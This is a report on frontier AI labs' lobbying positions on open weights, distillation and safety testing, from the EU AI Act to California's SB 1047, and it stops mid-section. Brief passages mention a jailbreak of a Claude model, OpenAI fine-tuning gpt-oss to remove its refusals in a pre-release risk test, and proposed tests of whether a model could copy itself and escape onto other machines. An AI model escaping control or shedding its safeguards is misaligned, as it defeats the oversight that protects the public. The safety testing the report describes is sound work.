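# What frontier AI labs have said about open-weight models, distillation and mandatory safety testing, and how lawmakers have used it

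## What the three disputes are about, and how a company's position is known

Frontier AI labs build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the best known in Europe is Mistral. Since 2022 these companies have told lawmakers in Washington, the US states and Brussels what they want on three questions: whether the law should protect or restrict models that anyone can download, whether it should punish a developer who copies a rival's model by training on its outputs, and whether it should require safety tests before a model is released. Lawmakers cite these answers when they write and vote on bills, so it matters exactly what a company said and which legislative text it was talking about.

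### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of them, in a file of up to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps that file on its own servers or those of a licensed host, and customers send requests to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss from August 2025, though the training data and code may stay private. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code. For example, the research institute AI2 publishes its OLMo models with the training data, training code and evaluation methods.

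People in the industry often blur the last distinction. Microsoft's *OpenAI's open-source model* uses "open-source" in its headline and "open-weight" in its text for the same release. The choice of word matters in a statute. An open-source protection is a rule that exempts openly released models from a duty or bars the state from restricting their release, and which models it covers depends on the definition its drafters pick. The strictest candidate is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, written partly to inform regulators and partly to counter "openwashing", the use of the label for models with restrictive licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, of sixteen notable open releases checked against that definition, none came with the recipe for the training data that it requires, so a protection that followed the definition would have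 covered none of them.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers, and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models. The political dispute is about unauthorised distillation, in which a developer distils someone else's closed model against the owner's terms of use, often through false accounts. Companies also call this a distillation attack. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* reported that Anthropic, in a letter to the US Senate's banking committee, accused the Chinese company Alibaba of carrying out the largest known attack of this kind on Claude. Anthropic is an interested party, and its accusation needs checking like any other.

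### Tests, audits and the power to block

A safety testing mandate is a legal duty to test a model for specified dangers, usually before release. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a mandate that would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Testing also happens without a mandate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure until CAISI had run more tests, although no binding release standard existed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI publicly criticised the delay.

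The examples for the remaining terms come from the companies' own proposals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

- A third-party audit is a review of a developer or its model by an outside body. Some auditors would probe the model itself for dangers. Google proposes annual audits by established audit firms that would at first only check whether a company followed its own stated process.
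- A transparency law requires a developer to publish a safety plan and report incidents, but not to pass a test. OpenAI wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits; take away the audits and a pure transparency law remains.
- Blocking power is legal authority for a government or court to stop or reverse a model's release. Anthropic proposes a new agency that could block a model if it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
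- Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Anthropic opposes it unless the federal law at least matches the standards in Anthropic's own proposal.

The term "mandatory testing" can obscure a large disagreement over the power to block a model's release. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body but has left open whether it could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release and instead offers the government partly trained models and technical staff.

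### Why the three questions are linked

The main link is that nobody can recall released weights. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government issued an emergency export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all users, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* recounted. If the same weakness had been found in an open-weight model, no directive could have shut off the copies already on other people's machines. In a July 2026 post, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026), Amodei argued that guardrails are hard to apply to open-weight models, that their use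 is hard to monitor, and that a developer cannot withdraw the weights.

So a test has to happen before release to change anything. It also has to cover retrained versions of the model, because users can train an open-weight model until it stops refusing requests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes one such test. Before the release, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and produced a version for each field that no longer refused requests. They and outside testers then measured what these versions could do. Neither version reached the level that OpenAI's internal risk policy calls "high", and the company went ahead with the release. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision.

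Some also defend the permanence of open release. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to worry about the developer retiring the model, whereas every application built on a retired Claude model has to switch models or stop working, as AI Central pointed out. Nvidia, the chip maker, argues that misuse isn't unique to open models and that defenders need AI they can inspect and run themselves. These arguments are about whether open release is worth its risks, and they don't change the point about timing.

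Distillation also links the three disputes, because it can transfer a closed model's abilities to an open one. The closed model's owner may have tested it thoroughly and added safeguards. A developer who trains on its outputs gains some of its abilities but none of the safeguards on the owner's servers, and may then publish the new model's weights. This is one reason Amodei asks for action against industrial-scale distillation alongside mandatory tests. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights instead urged policymakers not to treat distillation as misappropriation in itself and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal frameworks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026).

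In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones on a common index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka did not measure dangerous abilities, and his figures cannot show how much of the catching up comes from distillation. But if dangerous abilities spread at a similar pace, a testing rule that covered only closed models would give a few months of protection before open-weight models caught up.

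A testing requirement that applies equally to everyone can still restrict open release if only large firms can meet it. OpenAI's gpt-oss test drew on the company's own training systems, and a university group or a small start-up may have nothing comparable. Drafters usually respond with thresholds. Under a compute threshold, a rule applies only above a certain amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A revenue threshold exempts developers whose income or spending falls below a limit. Both have flaws. A compute threshold can cover a laboratory that trains large models but earns little from them, and a revenue threshold can exempt a capable laboratory with few customers. Much of the argument over whether a given bill is "anti-open-source" is about where these thresholds are set and what the test would cost.

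### What each company sells and gives away

How a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to models that only they control. Nvidia gains from every model that adds to demand for its chips. Open-weight models widen its market because they can run in many smaller data centres whose owners, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own chips.

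Most of the companies offer both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI's *All models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra first and also has a category for open-weight models. Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. At the start of December, Mistral's latest open release was Clipstral, a model for searching images, video and text, according to *Open source*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Anthropic is the exception. Masnick's hostile commentary, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), noted that the company had so far refused to release any open-weight model.

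| Company | What it sells | What it releases openly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to the closed Claude models | No model as of July 2026, according to Masnick |
| OpenAI | Access to closed GPT models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Google | Access to the closed Gemini models, cloud computing, advertising | Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0, according to AI Central |
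| Meta | Advertising; paid access to Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer; in August 2026 it also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Access to the closed Grok models | Older Grok models, starting with Grok-1 in 2024 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing, including hosted OpenAI models | Its small Phi models; it also distributes gpt-oss |
| Mistral | Hosted models and services for businesses | Clipstral and other models, under Apache 2.0 |
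| Nvidia (supplier) | Chips for training and running models | Its Nemotron models |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's own pages. The Google, Meta and Mistral entries come from secondary reports, so their details deserve a little more caution. A company's entry in the table is also a weaker guide to its position than one might expect. Google and OpenAI both sell mostly closed models, but both signed the July 2026 letter.

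### How strong the evidence for a position is

A claim that a company "supports" or "opposes" something may rest on a signed document or on a rumour. From strongest to weakest, the usual kinds of evidence are these:

1. A signed statement, or a proposal published under the company's name. In Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, the sentence "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" has a named author and a date.
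2. Testimony before a legislature. It is public and includes answers to unfriendly questions, though people speak more loosely than they draft.
3. A comment filed with a government agency. The company has worded it with care, but within the questions that the agency chose to ask.
4. A letter on a bill. For that one bill it may be the best evidence of all, as long as the text has not changed since.
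5. A spokesperson's confirmation to a reporter, often a sentence or two without its context.
6. A lobbying disclosure, which the law requires but which gives no direction.
7. A report from unnamed sources, which outsiders cannot check.

The ranking measures how firmly a piece of evidence ties the company to a position. Even highly ranked evidence can misrepresent what the company wants, since a company can publish one thing and ask for another in a private meeting.

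An IT-Online article contains evidence from both the top and the bottom of the list. It made the unattributed claim that OpenAI and Anthropic "are said to be lobbying for more restrictions", then reported Amodei's signed denial that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. The signed post is the better evidence on whether Anthropic sought a ban, but it does not refute the broader claim about restrictions. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in the same post, and in the view of a critic such as Masnick, the measures Anthropic does support would take away what makes open models useful.

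Published documents have their own weaknesses, and can be out of date or incomplete. For Microsoft, Pielemeier and colleagues relied mainly on a blueprint from 2023, although most of the other companies' documents were far more recent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not mention external audits in his August 2026 essay, but this does not show that Meta opposes them.

### What a lobbying report contains

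US law requires organisations that spend more than a small amount on lobbying Congress or senior federal officials to register and to file a report, form LD-2, every quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains what the report contains. The company gives a code for each general issue area and describes the specific issues, with bill numbers where a bill exists. It names its lobbyists and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It also gives a good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

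A company does not have to state on the form which side it took. The rules require more than a bill number, because the public must be able to learn the subject from the report itself, but a neutral description of the provisions is enough. Two companies on opposite sides of the same clause could therefore file identical wording. The form also does not break down total spending by issue, so a company that spent $1 million in a quarter and listed ten bills may have spent nearly all of it on one.

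Several further rules make the figures easy to misread:

- A person counts as a lobbyist only after more than one contact with officials, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their time for that client over three months. A chief executive who flies in to see an official will usually fall below that, so the company includes the cost of the trip in its total and leaves the name out.
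- A company's total already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, which file reports of their own. Anyone who adds the two together counts the same money twice.
- Some companies use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which takes in state and grassroots lobbying, while others use the narrower federal one. Their totals are not strictly comparable.

An LD-2 can prove that a company lobbied on a bill, but evidence of whether the company supported or opposed it has to come from another source.

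### Principle, conditional support, endorsement

Clear public statements can still commit a company to different degrees. Support for a principle commits it the least. Amodei's call for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models does not commit him to backing any particular bill that would require it, and a company can favour testing in general while opposing each draft bill. Support for a bill if amended is more specific, but its significance depends on the amendments, since asking to fix a definition is very different from asking to delete the enforcement section. OpenAI's partial support for the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, is in this second category. A company endorses a bill when it backs the text as it stands, by number or name, and the endorsement covers only that version.

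Letters need to be read with the same care. Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter, but Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of it, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reported. He disputed its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

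## Licences, the EU AI Act and open weights, 2022 to 2024

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. A system that screens job applicants or grades exams would be "high-risk". Before selling it, the provider would have to document it, arrange human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements). General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a poem for one customer and rank job applicants for another. Legislators had to decide whether the developer or the customer should be responsible for these duties, and the frontier labs had a great deal to lose if the duties fell on developers.

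### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

In the spring of 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the member states' half of the legislature), proposed that the Act cover general-purpose AI. That June, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. The public learned of it in June 2023, when Time published it with Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), a report based on freedom of information requests.

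OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Its most important request was to change an exemption in Article 4c of the French draft. The article would exempt providers from the high-risk duties if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would favour providers that never studied misuse, because those that did would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption. It proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

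The objection was good, but the replacement would have let developers exempt themselves from the high-risk duties based on their own assessments. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Time, summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI made three other requests:

- A report from two European Parliament committees would have added to the high-risk list any system whose text a reader could mistake for human writing, along with some systems that imitate real people in audio or video. OpenAI feared that this would cover both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E. It asked legislators to rely on the draft's disclosure rules instead.
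- The draft required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted an exception for safety updates that the provider did not expect to harm anyone. If harm emerged later, the provider would undo the update and go through an assessment before restoring it.
- The draft's categories for education and employment were broad enough to cover drafting a job description or an exam question. OpenAI offered wording that covered only systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them.

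OpenAI's case in the paper depended on keeping its own weights closed, though it did not discuss open weights. It could vet customers, monitor their use and stop repeat abusers because they could reach GPT-3 only through its API. A developer that released its weights could have written the same exclusions but could hardly have enforced them.

### Whether the white paper changed the law

The European Parliament adopted its position on the Act on 14 June 2023. Perrigo reported that the text left out the clause about text that passes for human writing, along with earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Parliament instead created a category of "foundation models" with a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Time that it supported the new category. Leufer also pointed to a new exemption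 for systems that merely assist human decisions, which he thought closely matched what OpenAI wanted. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for."

The order of events does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since many others wanted the same thing. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Trade associations from several countries lobbied on the French proposal through a joint paper, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. In October 2022, the US government warned in a non-paper, an unofficial discussion document, that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open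 Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

OpenAI sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but Parliament both introduced and dropped the clause on human-looking text. OpenAI may well have made the same case to members of Parliament, but the paper isn't evidence that it did. The debate had also changed by then. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months after sending the paper, and the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). A draft that copied OpenAI's distinctive wording, or an official who credited the company with a change, would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

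Parliament's text, which Time called the "final text", was only an opening position for talks with the member states. The law the EU adopted in 2024 is a better basis for judging OpenAI's record, which is mixed by that measure.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Matches the request, though these models have a separate chapter of duties |
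| Drop the clause on text that passes for human writing | Matches: the clause is absent, and Article 50 contains labelling duties |
| Exempt safety updates from a new conformity assessment | Mostly doesn't match: the Act spares changes that the provider planned in its original assessment, but has no general exception for safety updates |
| Narrow the education and employment categories | Matches in part: the categories remain broad, but Article 6 exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks |

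Perrigo also accused OpenAI of asking for regulation in public while seeking less of it in private. The company replied that EU policymakers had requested its views and that it had commented on the draft as it then stood. The white paper fits the accusation, at least for products already on sale. But the rules that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly requesting by 2023 were mainly for more powerful models that did not exist yet.

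### The licensing proposals of 2023

Altman made that request in its fullest form on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. A senator asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Altman gave these:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
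2. The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other machines.
3. Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Altman was asking for mandatory safety testing, third-party audits and blocking power together. This went further than most of what the companies would support later, and the closest later proposal is the agency Anthropic proposed in 2026. However, Altman was speaking about a principle, as no bill was under discussion, and he told another senator that existing models did not require a licensing agency. He wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

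When asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, and gave two examples off the cuff: models that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and models that can help create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community to continue working below the line under a lighter framework, although he thought they "still may need" some rules.

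Altman proposed to exempt open-source developers because their models were less capable, not because they were open. An open-weight model above the threshold would have needed a licence like any other. Because revoking a licence would not recall downloaded weights, the agency would probably have refused to license an open model whenever it had serious doubts. In practice, the proposal was therefore harder on powerful open models than on closed ones.

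Licensing also raised a commercial worry, because a licence can protect the companies that already have one. Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether the concentration of AI in a few companies was dangerous. Altman said it had benefits, because a regulator would have fewer frontier developers to watch, but also dangers, because consumers needed a choice. Critics of licensing could take his point about regulators as an admission, but it doesn't settle whether his motive was safety or commercial advantage, because licensing would serve both.

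The other witnesses disagreed with him and with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. She said she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration applies to drugs, and an agency that could recall products after release. One example that worried him was Auto-GPT, open-source software that outside developers had built around OpenAI's technology and that gave a model access to the internet and to source code.

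Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, backed licensing nine days later. Its president, Brad Smith, presented a five-point blueprint, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023). According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, the points included a legal framework with licences for powerful foundation models and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Smith joined OpenAI's call for a new regulator that would combine licensing with testing standards and mandatory disclosure, CNN (2023) reported. In June, Microsoft presented the blueprint to European readers in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023).

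In a white paper the same week, Google instead asked for existing regulators to update their rules for AI and report regularly on gaps in the law, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Such reports could have led to a new regulator later, but Google did not request one. "Big Tech" therefore had no single position, since two of the closest commercial partners in AI were asking for licences while IBM and Google were asking for something much weaker.

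Senators Blumenthal and Hawley then turned the idea into a legislative framework, an outline for a bill, with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, published in September 2023, supported this approach and praised its balance. This was stronger support than Altman's testimony because it backed a specific proposal. It did not endorse a bill, however, since the framework left most of the operative wording to be written later.

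Congress did not enact the framework, and OpenAI later changed its position. Lawmakers who quote Altman in favour of licences are citing his 2023 view. In May 2025 he told the Senate that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). By then another party controlled the Senate, and senators were asking how to win a race with other countries.

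### Meta's case for open release

Meta had the most to lose from a licensing requirement that developers of open weights could not easily meet. In February 2023 it offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within days someone leaked the weights online. In June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before distributing the model. Meta widened access in July, when it let the public, including most businesses, download Llama 2.

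Zuckerberg set out Meta's reasoning most fully in a July 2024 essay published with the much larger Llama 3.1. He argued that developers want models they can adapt, run on their own machines and keep without depending on a supplier. He considered open models safer because more people can examine them, and he thought large institutions running capable AI could keep smaller malicious actors in check. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China could steal the weights anyway. He acknowledged that Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

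The benefits of control and customisation are real, and a licensing agency would have had to weigh them. The claim that large institutions can contain small attackers is weaker, because it is a prediction about the balance between attack and defence, which may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

Meta used the term "open source" loosely for Llama. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and Meta did not publish the training data. Whether a model counted as open source soon mattered, because EU negotiators were writing an exemption for open models into the AI Act.

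### The European fight of late 2023

By autumn 2023 the EU's negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, which was close to IBM's position in Washington.

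Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, argued the same. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the Act should regulate products, not the models they are built on. Mistral also had an unusually good connection to the French government through Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser to the company and held a stake in it. The German developer Aleph Alpha lobbied in Berlin. As with OpenAI's white paper, agreement between a company and a government does not prove that one persuaded the other. France and Germany had their own industrial reasons to want national AI champions, and may have listened to these companies because they already agreed with them.

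Parliament refused to give up binding duties, and negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December 2023. Every general-purpose model would have some legal duties, but the heaviest would apply only to models with "systemic risk", and open models outside that group would be partly exempt. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that Europe was regulating things it did not yet produce, but the member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

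Later that month Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because the case for sparing Mistral had rested partly on its being an independent European champion of open models. Mistral continued to release open-weight models, and its lobbying had not amounted to a promise never to sell closed ones.

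### How the enacted rule works

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains the two tiers for American companies, which must comply if they want to operate in the EU. The rule works in four steps for an open-weight model.

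Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from its documentation and information duties, but not from its two duties on copyright and training content. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it does not require the provider to release the training data. Publishing the weights is still not enough, since a model whose licence has restrictions like Llama's may not qualify.

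A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, however open it is. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

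**The testing duty.** Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI endorsed that code, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

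Llama 3.1 shows where the threshold fell. A standard estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta's largest version had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, which put the leading open-weight model of the day in the stricter tier nine days before the Act came into force. Mistral's early open models were far smaller and stayed below the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation they have used. It is also crude, since a smaller model can become dangerous through better training methods or distillation from a larger one.

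The EU's rule makes evaluation mandatory but, unlike Altman's proposal, does not require a licence. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, and the Act sets no minimum score for a model. After release, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is a serious threat for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it can only stop the official downloads in the EU and expose the provider to fines, so the evaluation is the Act's main protection for open-weight models.

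### The American consultation on open weights

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI left policy on open weights undecided. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and to report on their risks and benefits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out this work. It asked for public comments in February 2024.

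In its March comment, OpenAI defended closed release for its most capable models without asking for a ban on open ones. It said that it and Microsoft had cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. OpenAI considered the evidence on catastrophic risks from future models uncertain, and wanted developers to assess each model before deciding how to release it. This was milder than Altman's testimony ten months earlier, when he had wanted an agency to make the final decision.

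That month Anthropic took a slightly more demanding position in an essay on third-party testing. It accepted that most existing AI systems were safe to release openly, but it wanted outside testing to cover open models too, and it recognised that tests might one day show a model to be too dangerous to publish. Meta considered open release safer, as Zuckerberg's essay made plain, but the companies disagreed more about who should decide whether to release future models openly than about the models of 2024.

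In a report published on 30 July 2024, NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government leave developers free to publish weights for now, while collecting evidence on the capabilities and uses of open models, setting indicators that would signal rising danger, and keeping the ability to act, including by restricting access to a particular class of model.

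## California's SB 1047, 2024

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. California's legislature worked on the bill while federal officials were still consulting the public on open weights.

SB 1047 is the best-documented case of AI companies trying to change a bill, because several of them sent signed letters about particular drafts. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, among others, so a complaint that was accurate in June could be wrong by September.

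### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Llama 3.1, trained with roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have needed more than two and a half times as much computation to qualify. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would set the compute threshold, but it could not lower the $100 million threshold.

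The bill targeted "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting criminally with little human oversight. The definition also covered other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

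A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. This was a safety plan that set out how the company would test the model and what would make it order a shutdown. The company had to publish the plan, with redactions for secrets and public safety.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
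3. After release, it had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was complying with the law.

The shutdown duty covered training runs, as well as any models and modified copies that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut off their access.

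Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the testing rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that was up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus damages. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, but developers did not need a licence or other state approval to release a model.

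Someone who fine-tuned another company's covered model took on these duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer still had to consider what people below that threshold might do with its model.

### The companies' letters

Meta criticized the bill in a five-page letter in June 2024, signed by Rob Sherman, a vice president for policy. Sherman argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly by holding them liable for situations they could not prevent, as the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported. He also objected that no benchmarks existed for the required tests and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

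The point about benchmarks was reasonable in 2024, but it is a stronger argument against a law that prescribes particular tests than against SB 1047, which mostly required each company to devise its own.

The Markup (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters against the bill and, like Meta, said little in them about its whistleblower protections. Google's opposition fits its 2023 request that existing regulators handle AI. Microsoft's is more surprising because a year earlier it had backed licensing for powerful models, which is stricter than what SB 1047 required.

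Trade groups used stronger language. In a veto request of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The final text doesn't support either phrase. By then the bill required developers to take reasonable care, and a developer that did so and met its other duties would not have violated the law merely because someone misused its model.

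OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) argued that dangers such as biological weapons were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Kwon mentioned open models once, saying that federal authorities should manage the trade-offs between open and closed release. Unlike Meta, he did not claim that the bill would harm open source.

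Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing rules on weapons risks but not to the testing duties. The bill also partly addressed Kwon's objection. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that later became CAISI.

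Altman had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency in 2023, so OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting him. But none of the federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would, as he described them, have required safety tests. They would have backed the institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education.

### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

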